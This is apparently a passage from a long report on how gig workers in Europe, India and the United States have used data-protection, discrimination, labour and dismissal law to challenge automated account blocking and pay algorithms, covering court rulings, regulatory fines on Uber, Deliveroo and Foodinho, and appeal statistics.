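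Data protection authorities in the EU must be independent of the companies they supervise. They can inspect a platform's records, which is essential if the platform insists that an employee looked at the photographs. Karnataka's act expressly lets the board ask platforms for "aggregated data" on work done through them, but does not mention individual files or the software. The board could therefore learn how many couriers a platform blocked in December without seeing Anita's file.

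## Have workers and regulators been able to enforce the European rights?

Workers and regulators have won most of the best-known European cases about algorithmic management, but few of the workers got their accounts back or received money for lost work. The main cases concern ride-hailing drivers in Amsterdam and food couriers in Italy. Spain took a different approach in 2021, giving workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms.

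### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

In 2020, a group of drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Some had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, and others wanted to know how its software matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Drivers also sued Ola, which then operated in Britain. All the drivers worked in Britain except one, who worked in Portugal. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers on behalf of members of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union.

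The drivers accused of fraud initially lost in the district court in March 2021. Uber told the court that its software only detected possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, so it found no fully automated decision and refused the drivers information about the algorithm, according to EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog. In the Ola case, the same court ordered the company to explain an automated decision to deduct money from drivers' pay. The blog describes this as the first time a court had made an organisation explain a fully automated decision under the GDPR.

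The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber's staff checks in April 2023. Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling. Uber had sent the drivers deactivation notices without speaking to them or hearing their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

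Uber described much the same procedure to both courts. The district court relied on the description, but the Court of Appeal expected Uber to show that the checks could change the result. The Court of Appeal's approach helps workers, who have no access to the platform's records.

The appeal rulings also covered more than closed accounts. Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information, including those about Uber's matching system, the fares it calculated in advance and Ola's "fraud probability score". The court held that the right to this information applies only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it must have judged that these systems make such decisions. A courier like Anita, whose job offers fell by a third, could rely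 on these rulings.

Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors their systems used and, at an aggregated level, how much weight each factor carried. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court found that refusing all disclosure was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

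Metikoš considers the rulings a partial victory because the court applied the right only to fully automated decisions. He argues that the English and French texts of the GDPR also allow a broader reading, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation of a partly automated decision in 2020. He concedes that the wording is unclear and the court's reading is understandable. The limit matters most where an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on the software. Platform workers will need the broader reading less once their governments implement the Platform Work Directive.

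Uber did not fully comply with an order to give information to two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay them 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The penalties punished Uber for withholding information but did not compensate the drivers for lost earnings or reopen their accounts.

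Another Amsterdam judgment, made public in April 2021, did more for the drivers. It annulled Uber's automated decisions, including the deactivation of their accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared, so nobody disputed the drivers' version of events, and Uber later said it would contest the order. The judgment is therefore weak evidence that a court would restore accounts after hearing both sides.

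### The 825 million euro fine on Uber

The largest penalty began with a separate complaint in France. Brahim Ben Ali, who led a drivers' movement, and 170 other drivers had the support of PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain data from apps. According to its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association's research found that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, with no warning or chance to appeal.

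The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took the drivers' complaint to CNIL, the French data protection authority. PersonalData.IO dates the complaint to 2019, whereas CNIL dates it to 2020 and says the group added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", one authority investigates a company that operates in several countries and cooperates with the others on the result.

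The French complaint led to three fines. The first, of 10 million euros in December 2023, concerned drivers' access to information. The Dutch authority found in *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) that Uber had offered its guidance notes to drivers only in English and had not answered a request for access in an easily accessible form. A French driver who wanted to challenge a block could therefore receive his data and still struggle to understand it. The second fine, of 290 million euros in 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards.

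The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, finally dealt with the deactivations. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and automatically blocked accounts when it detected possible fraud or ratings that were too low. "There was no human assessment here," the authority stated (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *When the Algorithm Fires You*). Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the software treated some detours as attempts to raise the fare and flagged other drivers for apparently accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Suspected fraud and low ratings both led to temporary blocks, and low ratings led to permanent ones if they persisted.

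The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and had not given drivers the information about those decisions that Article 13 requires. Uber has since ended both infringements, according to the EDPB.

The fine was 824,990,000 euros, the second largest under the GDPR after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The authority based it on Uber's 2025 turnover, and Rijo calculates that it is about 46 percent of the legal maximum. Because the calculation uses recent turnover, a growing company can face a larger fine for old conduct if the investigation takes longer. The authority did not publish how much of the fine was for each infringement.

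Uber disputes the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. But *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Uber's records should show on appeal whether staff took part in the permanent deactivations. The length of a suspension could also matter on appeal, because Article 22 applies only to decisions that affect a person significantly. A week without income would clearly meet that test, but an hour's suspension on a quiet morning might not.

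Uber's main argument about the amount is that few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how many people the conduct harmed.

In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber also argues that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's present system includes human reviews and a right to appeal. The authority agrees that the conduct has stopped. Pressure from drivers and regulators may have led Uber to change, but it may have had other reasons, and nobody outside the company can easily check how thorough its new reviews are.

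Uber has appealed. Under Dutch law it does not have to pay while the appeal is pending, and the final amount could be much lower. Rijo cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies had overturned or were still challenging nearly 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines.

The fine amounts to about 4.8 million euros for each of the 171 drivers who complained, but the money goes to the state, not to them. Neither the EDPB's summary nor CNIL's mentions an order to reopen accounts or repay lost income. Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for compensation. In that case, Uber could argue that an employee looking at the same ratings or fraud signals would have blocked the same drivers. The drivers would then need evidence that a proper check would have changed the result, and Uber holds much of that evidence.

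### Italy: discrimination law, privacy fines and dismissal law

Italian couriers have relied on several areas of law, with different results. Three unions in the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, took Deliveroo to court in Bologna over how it allocated shifts. Booking opened on Mondays at 11 a.m. for couriers with the best statistics, at 3 p.m. for the next group and at 5 p.m. for everyone else, by which time the better shifts had often gone.

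One statistic measured how often couriers worked at the busiest weekend times. Another measured reliability, which fell if a courier missed a booked shift without cancelling it at least 24 hours in advance. Couriers who fell ill on the day of a shift or joined a strike lost points just as they would for oversleeping, and could get worse shifts the following week.

Deliveroo argued that it treated everyone the same. In December 2020 the court held that this uniform treatment was discriminatory, because a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The court also pointed out that Deliveroo already made exceptions for couriers who had had an accident on a previous shift or whose app had failed, so it could have made them for illness and strikes too.

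The unions won without first getting an explanation of the algorithm. Under discrimination law, they only had to present facts that suggested discrimination, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. Deliveroo did not explain in detail how it calculated the statistics, which counted against it. The Platform Work Directive similarly shifts the burden of proof for retaliation claims, but not for a courier's claim that the platform blocked her by mistake.

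The court ordered Deliveroo to pay 50,000 euros to the unions and to publish the decision. Individual couriers got no back pay for the shifts they had missed. Deliveroo had abandoned the booking system the month before, so the ruling did not change how it allocated shifts. But the ruling made clear that platforms could not avoid discrimination law by having software rank couriers.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, inspected two delivery platforms in 2019 and fined both in 2021. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, had to pay 2.6 million euros, and Deliveroo 2.5 million. The Foodinho case affected about 19,000 couriers. The company used feedback from customers and restaurants, and data on how couriers worked, to calculate a score that gave some couriers priority in booking shifts. The authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the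 system or ensured that the results were accurate. It also had no procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. Deliveroo's failings were similar. It also recorded the locations of about 8,000 couriers every 12 seconds and kept their routes for six months.

The authority ordered both companies to correct these problems, which helps couriers still on the platforms more than a fine alone. A Milan court annulled Foodinho's fine as excessive, but Italy's Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2023.

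The orders did not solve the problem at Foodinho. In October 2022 a courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a collision in Florence while making a delivery. Foodinho then notified him in a standard message that it had deactivated his account for not complying with its terms. The Garante opened another investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho 5 million euros for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It found that the company had still not given couriers adequate ways to contest automated decisions, and that its app had sent their location to other companies even when they were not working.

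The authority ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages and have trained staff review automated decisions. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities. A courier in Anita's position could have used that finding to challenge the face check itself, whatever its result. But three years after its first fine, Foodinho was again in breach of rules on automated decisions. That fine, of a few million euros, had apparently not been enough to make the company build a working review procedure.

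Dismissal law has produced a fuller remedy. In November 2020 a court in Palermo held that Marco Tuttolomondo, a Foodinho courier, was really an employee and that the company had unlawfully dismissed him by blocking his account. The court ordered Foodinho to reinstate him and pay his lost wages. He won the case in the same year that he was blocked, but he first had to prove that he was an employee.

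Recent court decisions in Italy also concern employment status more than explanations. According to Eurofound's *All initiatives*, the Supreme Court classified food delivery riders as subordinate workers in October 2025, and in 2026 a court placed Foodinho under supervision in a dispute over its couriers' classification. If other courts follow the Supreme Court, couriers whose accounts are blocked could use dismissal rules and rely less on data protection law.

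### Spain: information for workers' representatives

Spain's "rider law" took effect in August 2021. It presumes that delivery couriers are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. It also gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects working conditions, hiring or job retention. This right applies in every company with employee representatives, including banks and supermarkets.

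This is general disclosure, so a courier can't use it to demand the reasons for her own suspension. However, representatives could use the answer to check whether the platform had applied its own rules to her. They could also compare the experiences of several couriers, which one worker can rarely do alone.

Only workers' representatives could request the information, and most delivery platforms had none. Glovo, the largest platform, continued to treat most of its couriers as self-employed after the law took effect. Those couriers did not elect a works council, so nobody had a legal right to the information on their behalf. Labour inspectors imposed penalties of 79 million euros on Glovo in 2022, but the company did not announce until December 2024 that it would employ its couriers. The collective right therefore had little effect for more than three years at the platform where it might have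 mattered most.

Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021. Uber Eats turned to subcontractors, which created another difficulty for representatives. They could question the subcontractor that employed the couriers, but it did not design the app and might not know how the app distributed orders.

Just Eat employed its couriers and signed a collective agreement with Spain's two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT, in December 2021. The agreement requires the company to inform representatives about its algorithms and sets up a joint committee to discuss them. The unions thus obtained more than the law offers, since it requires companies to provide information but not to negotiate. Being recognised bargaining partners probably helped them as much as the new right did.

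There is little evidence that works councils at other companies have received useful information or changed a system because of it. The labour ministry published a guide in 2022 on what companies should disclose, including the data and variables they use. But a company that refuses to inform workers' representatives can normally be fined no more than 7,500 euros. The law does not require the company to pay for an expert, so a warehouse's works council might receive a technical description of a shift-planning system and be unable to judge whether it was complete.

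In Italy, unions have used the courts to enforce a similar right more directly. In 2023 a court in Palermo held that Foodinho had acted against the unions by refusing to give them information about its automated systems, and ordered it to disclose that information. The unions relied on a 2022 decree that requires employers to inform both workers and unions. Such an order may put more pressure on a company than a small fine, because the unions can return to court if the company does not comply.

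### Why so few workers got their accounts back

| Case | Who brought it | How long it took | What workers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, Amsterdam | Drivers, with a union and an NGO | Sued in 2020, won on appeal in 2023 | Right to data and explanations; penalties for Uber's delay |
| Uber fine | 171 drivers, through human rights group | Conduct from 2018, fine in 2026, appeal pending | No payment from the fine |
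| Deliveroo, Bologna | Three unions | Ruling in December 2020, after the system had ended | 50,000 euros for the unions |
| Foodinho and Deliveroo fines | Italian authority | Inspections in 2019, fines in 2021 | Orders to correct the systems |
| Second Foodinho fine | Italian authority | Courier's death in 2022, fine in 2024 | Orders on human review, messages and facial data |
| Foodinho, Palermo | One courier | Blocked and reinstated by court order in 2020 | His job and lost wages |

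Unions or NGOs supported most of the cases that workers brought. They could spread the cost, combine data from many workers, and continue after an individual driver had found another job. Without them, some workers might not have known they had a case. Rijo reports a survey by the Dutch authority, published in April 2026, in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about their right to human intervention. The Italian fines are an exception, because the authority acted after its own inspections and news of a courier's death. A regulator that acts on its own initiative can help workers who have no organisation, but it needs enough staff to look for problems before anyone complains.

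The table also suggests why a successful data protection case rarely restores an account. The GDPR does not set out which reasons justify removing a worker, so a platform that loses can have a member of staff reconsider the decision and block the worker again. A labour court decides whether the platform's reason was good enough, and the courier in Palermo got his job back because the court recognised him as an employee.

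A Dutch court rejected blanket employee status for Uber drivers in January 2026, according to Eurofound, so drivers there can't assume that dismissal law covers them. The directive's right to redress may help them once the Netherlands writes it into national law.

Worker Info Exchange International has filed a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, as TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports. The claim concerns the software that sets pay and distributes rides, and it seeks compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm. The organisation alleges that the software subjects drivers to solely automated decisions, including profiling, in breach of the GDPR, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

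The claimants commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated from drivers' data that variable pay had cost affected drivers in Britain an average of 5,300 pounds a year since 2021, and those in the Netherlands 7,500 euros a year since 2022. Uber can challenge the sample and the method, since drivers' income also depends on demand and on how many other drivers are working.

The 2023 appeal rulings help the drivers because the Court of Appeal accepted that matching and pricing can be solely automated decisions with significant effects. But those cases were about access to information. To win compensation, the drivers must also defeat the argument that automation is necessary for the contract. Uber has a stronger case here than it had for closing accounts, because an employee has time to review a suspension but could not calculate every fare by hand while a passenger waits. The drivers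 could answer that software can calculate fares quickly from published rates for time and distance, as Uber's software did before 2020, without using personal data to vary each driver's pay.

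## Have workers been able to use the Indian rights?

Indian workers have had little chance to use these rights so far. Rajasthan went more than two years without writing the rules its law needed, and Telangana's rules took effect only on 14 November 2026. Karnataka opened a complaints system in the spring, but several of the country's biggest platforms have asked the state's High Court to strike down the whole law. Courts and regulators in Europe have ruled on particular blocked accounts, while the Indian evidence is mostly about the earlier step of whether a state can give a blocked courier somewhere to complain.

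### From an act to a working complaints system

Indian acts often state a duty and leave the details to rules that the government writes later. A gig-worker act may require platforms to register, for example, but leave the form, deadline and responsible office to the rules. Until the government writes those rules, a worker can have a legal right but nobody to hear her complaint.

Rajasthan passed India's first gig-worker law in July 2023. In November 2025, Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Cabinet Approves Welfare Law For Gig and Platform Workers* reported that the law remained unimplemented because the state had no rules. The Congress party, which had passed the law, lost power in Rajasthan in December 2023, and the next government may have had little interest in implementing its rival's law. The delay is an administrative failure, and it is not evidence against rights to explanation or review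 because the law does not contain them.

Telangana's act legally came into force on 2 June 2026, under the Government of Telangana's *G.O.Ms.No. 7* (2026), an order dated 1 June. On 3 August, however, Deccan Chronicle's *State Govt Finalises Guidelines For Gig Workers Welfare Act* (2026) reported that the state had not been able to bring the act into force for lack of operational guidelines, and that it would probably start on 15 August. The newspaper was in effect describing when the act would become usable. The rules did not come into force until 14 November, according to Reddy's *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr* (2026).

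The gap of more than five months matters to anyone a platform blocked during it. If a platform in Hyderabad had blocked Anita in July without an enquiry or seven days' notice, it would have broken a law already in force. She could have argued that in court, but she might not have found a committee to complain to.

It is too early to judge how the system works now. A platform's committee has 30 days to deal with a complaint, so even a worker who complained on 14 November may have to wait until 14 December.

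The welfare side has moved faster. At the launch on 14 November, Telangana's chief minister said the state had already set up its welfare board and was providing insurance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Reddy Fulfils Rahul Gandhi’s Promise to Secure Gig Workers* (2026). The scheme offers accident cover of 500,000 rupees and health cover of a million. Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the national parliament, whose party governs Telangana, told workers there that they lacked access even to their own data. He said the state would make payments transparent and give workers details of what they earn for each delivery (The New Indian Express' *Rahul Gandhi launches Telangana gig workers’ welfare scheme* (2026)). Anita could see from those details that Tuesday's trip paid less than Monday's, but to find out why, she would have to use the act's procedure for asking about automated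 systems.

### Karnataka: the platforms go to court

By the spring of 2026 Karnataka had got further than Telangana, with rules, a welfare board and an online portal for complaints. On 21 May the officer who runs the system sent notices directing platforms to set up the internal committees that hear workers' disputes. The state also accused some platforms of not cooperating and sent them show-cause notices, telling them to explain why the authorities should not act against them. The notices suggest that some large platforms did not yet have a committee.

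In June, the companies asked the High Court to cancel these notices, the act, the rules and the notification that created the board. Siddesh, in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act*, lists the petitioners as the platforms' trade association, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), and five companies: Eternal, which owns the food delivery app Zomato, the rival food delivery app Swiggy, the grocery app Zepto, the home services platform Urban Company and the logistics firm Valmo.

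Parliament and the states may both legislate on social security, but under Article 254 of the Constitution a national law normally prevails over a conflicting state law. The companies' main argument is that Parliament has "occupied" the field, because the Code on Social Security already covers the identification of gig workers, their welfare schemes and the platforms' contributions. They argue that a state therefore may not run a parallel system, even if a company could comply with both.

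Karnataka's advocate general replied that the two laws can coexist because the state's act deals specifically with gig workers in Karnataka, and pointed out that Rajasthan, Bihar and Telangana have similar laws. The national government sided with the platforms and called the act "parallel legislation", according to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC stays coercive action against Swiggy, Zomato, Zepto*. The government's support makes the challenge more serious because it administers the Code and can tell the court what the Code is meant to do, though the court interprets the Code for itself.

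The argument is strongest against the welfare fee, since the Code also makes platforms pay towards gig workers' social security. It is much weaker against the rules on information and termination, because the Code does not regulate how platforms allocate jobs or close accounts. A company can comply with the Code and still give a courier written reasons and 14 days' notice. Business Standard's *Telangana gig workers' law goes beyond Centre's social security framework* (2026) draws the same distinction about Telangana's law, which regulates the working relationship as well as benefits.

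Article 254 makes a state law void only to the extent of the conflict, so the court could cancel the fee and leave the rest of the act. Workers would then keep their right to notice, and the state would have to find other money for the board. The platforms can argue that the act is a single scheme and can't be divided, because the board that receives the fee also hears appeals from blocked workers.

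Uber filed its own petition, asking the court to strike down both the act and the rules. A different judge took it up on 28 July. Uber makes the same argument about the Code and adds that the rules go beyond the act, Siddesh reports in *Uber moves Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Act*. According to Uber, the act treats the state fee as a substitute for the national contribution and the rules do not follow this. If the court cancelled only the rules, platforms would also lose the fraud exception, which is probably the exception they need most.

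A judgment against Karnataka would not bind courts in Telangana or Bihar, but platforms there would cite it and could make the same argument about the Code.

### What the court's order means for a blocked courier

On 3 July, Justice M Nagaprasanna refused to suspend the act while the case continues. He ordered the petitioners to deposit the welfare fee for the second quarter of 2026 with the court within three weeks, and rejected their request to provide a bank guarantee instead. He said the state was asking for the money under a law, not "as a charity" (Siddesh, in *Gig Workers Act*). Given the deposit, the state could take "no coercive steps" against the petitioners until the next hearing, set for 14 August. Uber received the same protection on 28 July, on condition that it paid within three weeks.

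The protection runs from one hearing to the next, so the petitioning companies still have it in December only if the court has renewed it. While it lasts, the act remains law and the companies must still give their workers everything it requires, including reasons and notice, but the state can't punish them for failing to do so.

It is unclear how much the order covers. The judge linked the ban on coercive steps to the deposit. This supports a narrow reading, under which the state could not pursue the companies over unpaid fees but could still enforce their other duties. A broader reading, under which the ban covers those duties too, is more likely to prevail because the wording of the ban has no such limit and the petition also challenged the notices about dispute committees. The News Minute understood the order to protect companies that fail to implement the act's provisions in general.

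Suppose Anita works in Bengaluru for one of the petitioners, the court has renewed the order, and the platform blocks her on 4 December without notice or reasons. She can complain through the state's portal. If the platform has a committee, the committee can hear her case, since the order does not prevent a company from following the law. If it has none, no report will arrive within 14 days and her complaint will go to the welfare board. The board could probably find that the platform broke the act. But if the platform refused to reopen her account, the board could not fine it, and any other way of forcing it to comply would probably also count as a coercive step.

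The order restrains the state and not the workers, so a courier could still sue her platform for breach of contract if she could afford to. If her platform is not a party to the case, she can also rely on the board's full powers. IAMAI's other members might claim protection through their association, but Uber asked for its own instead of relying on that.

There was also very little time to test the system against these companies before the judge's order. A committee has up to 45 days to decide a case, and 45 days from the notices of 21 May ended on 5 July, two days after the order. Few successful complaints against Swiggy or Zomato in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of whether the rules on reasons and notice work. Platforms outside the litigation would be a better test, because a committee that never met or a board that never answered there would be a failure of the law.

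### Duplicate levies, cost and flexibility

The platforms told the court that they support welfare for gig workers but object to paying for it twice. IAMAI has also asked Karnataka to delay collecting the fee. It pointed out that the state act allows a fee of 1 to 5 percent of what a platform pays workers in Karnataka, on top of the Code's levy on turnover, Deccan Herald reported.

The state's share is currently small. Karnataka charges half a rupee for each ride or delivery by two-wheeler, three quarters of a rupee for a three-wheeler and one rupee for a car. If a delivery pays Anita 50 rupees, the fee adds 1 percent to the platform's cost. The judge called the sums "very meagre" compared with the platforms' service charges. The objection is stronger against the maximum fee the act permits than against the current one. The Code caps the national levy at 5 percent of payments to gig workers,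 so if the state also charged its 5 percent maximum, the two together could reach 10 rupees for every 100 that workers receive.

Reddy reports that the department responsible in Telangana expects the fee to raise 1.03 billion rupees a year at 1 percent and 2.06 billion at the maximum of 2 percent. Divided among nearly 600,000 workers, the higher figure is about 3,400 rupees each a year. Platforms must pay the fee themselves and may not deduct it from workers' pay, but the rule would not stop them from offering slightly less for the next delivery, and a worker would need to know how the software sets pay to notice.

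The platforms can also point to the state's record with similar funds. The court asked Karnataka how it would spend the fee, and mentioned earlier labour welfare funds that courts had found to be underused or misused. The state promised not to use the fee until the case is over, which protects the platforms if they win but means that couriers get no benefits from the money until then.

Karnataka's best reply on duplication is that the national scheme has hardly begun. *Constitution of National Social Security Board for Gig Workers Notified* (Sangeetha, 2026) reports that the government notified the national board only at the end of October 2026, nearly a year after the Code took effect. Business Standard notes that what workers receive under the Code depends on schemes the government has yet to put in place. This reply will weaken as the schemes start. Crediting one levy against the other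 would be a fair compromise that addresses the platforms' complaint about cost without affecting anyone's right to reasons or notice.

A column in Bar and Bench warns that too much regulation could lead platforms to freeze hiring, which would hurt young people who rely on them for quick cash. Pay rules are more likely than notice rules to cause a freeze, but notice rules could also make platforms more careful about whom they accept.

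According to the same column, Telangana's platforms might escape the act's penalties by hiring couriers through labour suppliers, a gap that could do more damage in practice. If the platform's software flagged Anita and a supplier then removed her, each company could blame the other, and the board would first have to work out which of them owed her an explanation.

### What workers report and what they strike for

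Blocked accounts were a common grievance before most of these laws existed. *Prisoners on Wheels?*, a 2024 study by the Indian campaign group PAIGAM with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed more than 10,000 app-based cab drivers and delivery workers in eight cities. More than 80 percent of both groups said account blocking affected them negatively. The question asked about workers' perceptions, so the result does not show how many had lost an account or how many of the blocks were mistakes. Discontented workers may also be overrepresented, because a campaign group may reach them more easily.

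Deepinder Goyal, then chief executive of Eternal, said in a podcast in January 2026 that Zomato removed about 5,000 delivery workers a month, with fraud among the reasons, while far more left of their own accord. That would be about 60,000 removals a year across India. If one in twenty were wrong, 3,000 people a year would have reason to use a complaints system at this platform alone. Platforms care about the fraud exception in Karnataka's rules because it would let them remove many of these workers without notice.

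The Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union and a national federation of app-based transport workers called strikes for 25 and 31 December 2025, two of the busiest days of the year for deliveries. They demanded fair and transparent pay, an end to ten-minute delivery promises, social security, and a stop to platforms blocking accounts without due process. The unions expected more than 100,000 workers to take part on New Year's Eve. Zomato's founder, Deepinder Goyal, announced afterwards that Zomato and its grocery app Blinkit had delivered a record number of orders that day. The strike could still have been as large as the unions expected, because platforms raised their payments for the evening and had several hundred thousand other couriers. Couriers who strike also risk having their accounts blocked, and they can't easily show that the strike was the reason.

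In Telangana, the 2026 strikes were partly about getting the new act to work. Drivers and couriers stopped work for 12 hours on 22 July, disrupting transport and food deliveries across the state, and unions called an indefinite strike from 8 August. According to Paul's *Telangana* (2026), the labour department brought platforms and unions together on the evening of 7 August. The unions postponed the strike for ten days after the labour minister promised to take their demands to the chief minister.

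ANI's *Telangana Gig Workers Postpone Strike for 10 Days After Govt Assurance* (2026) lists the unions' demands: fair minimum fares, strict enforcement of the national guidelines for taxi apps, and the welfare rules that the act needed. The first two concern pay. The third would also give a blocked worker a way to complain. The government did bring the welfare rules into force, but 98 days after the unions had given it ten days to act.

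## Do explanations and human review change decisions?

The laws in Europe and India are based on the assumption that workers are more likely to get their accounts back if they learn why they lost them or if a person reviews their case. The best evidence comes from the United States. It has no national law like the GDPR, but several cities and states have given drivers a right to appeal, and researchers, unions and city offices have counted some of the results.

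### How many blocks are mistakes?

Texas gives app workers some of the weakest protection in the United States. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 app workers there between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those forty said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing. This survey comes closer to a count of errors than PAIGAM's Indian survey, which asked whether account blocking affected workers rather than what had happened to them.

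The count is rough, though. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association working with Human Rights Watch, hired one platform worker in each of three cities to recruit others on social media and where couriers wait for orders. People who had lost an account may have been more willing to answer. The figure of nearly half of 40 also represents fewer than 20 people, and it leaves out mistakes the platforms never admitted.

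A third of the workers who had lost an account received no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal. Others received a wrong explanation. Shipt, a grocery delivery app, told a worker in Austin that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late, although her screenshots showed one late in more than 60. She took the online course Shipt demanded because she thought it would be less trouble than an appeal. Five days later, Shipt deactivated her account for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more before she could work again.

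Seattle has better records. In July 2021 it became the first American city to let ride-hailing drivers take a deactivation to arbitration, with help from a centre run by a union, Drivers Union. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington report, draws on about 1,400 of the centre's cases, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. About 80 percent of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). Over half of the deactivations concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence, a scan sent in place of an original document, or a false finding in an automated background check. About 44 percent concerned safety, including passengers' complaints.

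The 80 percent figure covers only drivers who qualified for representation, as *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) makes clear, so it does not show that 80 percent of all deactivations were wrong. Drivers who know that an accusation is true are less likely to ask for help. A reversal also does not always correct a mistake. If a driver renews an expired licence, the platform may have been right both to block him and to let him back. Lyft objected that the study looked only at the centre's cases and ignored the other ways drivers could request a review.

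Fewer than 4 percent of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing apps in Chicago got back on, according to Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*. This figure counts everyone the platforms removed, whether or not they appealed, so it does not necessarily contradict Seattle's records. If one removed driver in 20 appealed and four in five of those won, exactly 4 percent would get back on. Chicago's law provides for a hearing before a driver loses the city licence, but drivers told NBC Chicago that the companies get around it by deactivating them immediately. The two cities may therefore differ mainly in how many drivers reach an appeal.

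Two sources report opposite results for Uber and Lyft drivers who appeal deactivations in New York City. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals, claims to have got more than 4,000 reinstated in a year, or 90 percent of the cases it opened. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a survey by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund in which 95 percent of the 154 drivers who had appealed against a deactivation by Uber were still locked out. The guild's president suggested that fraudulent responses had distorted the survey, and Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* quotes Uber and Lyft disputing it. Both figures could be accurate even without fraud, because a survey about deactivation probably attracts drivers who are still locked out, and a guild can choose which cases to open.

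### Appeals that cost the platform money

Drivers throughout Washington State have had a right of appeal since January 2023. They can use it when a company has blocked them for three or more consecutive days, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. A state-approved agreement between Uber and Drivers Union first gives both sides 30 days to settle informally and requires Uber to answer a driver's questions about the block within two weeks, according to the department's announcement, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. If the talks fail, the company must show a panel that it had just cause, meaning a sufficient reason, for removing the driver. The panel includes a neutral person both sides have accepted, and its decision is binding and can include back pay.

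Neither the EU directive nor Karnataka's act offers all of this. The directive sets a deadline for reviews but no general standard for what counts as a good reason. Karnataka's act requires a "valid" reason but doesn't mention back pay.

Most cases end in a settlement, so the panel rarely has to decide. Companies may settle partly because delay costs them money. Under the formula that Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe, a driver who wins can recover her average daily earnings from the 12 weeks before the block, with 12 percent interest. If the company does not supply her earnings or accept her evidence of them, the rate is 200 dollars a day.

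By late 2024, Drivers Union had got more than 1,400 drivers reactivated and recovered about $3.5 million for drivers. In October 2025, it reported nearly 2,000 drivers reactivated and $11.5 million recovered as achievements of the past year, according to The Stand's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025). However, the number of drivers could be a running total, and the $11.5 million includes other labour claims.

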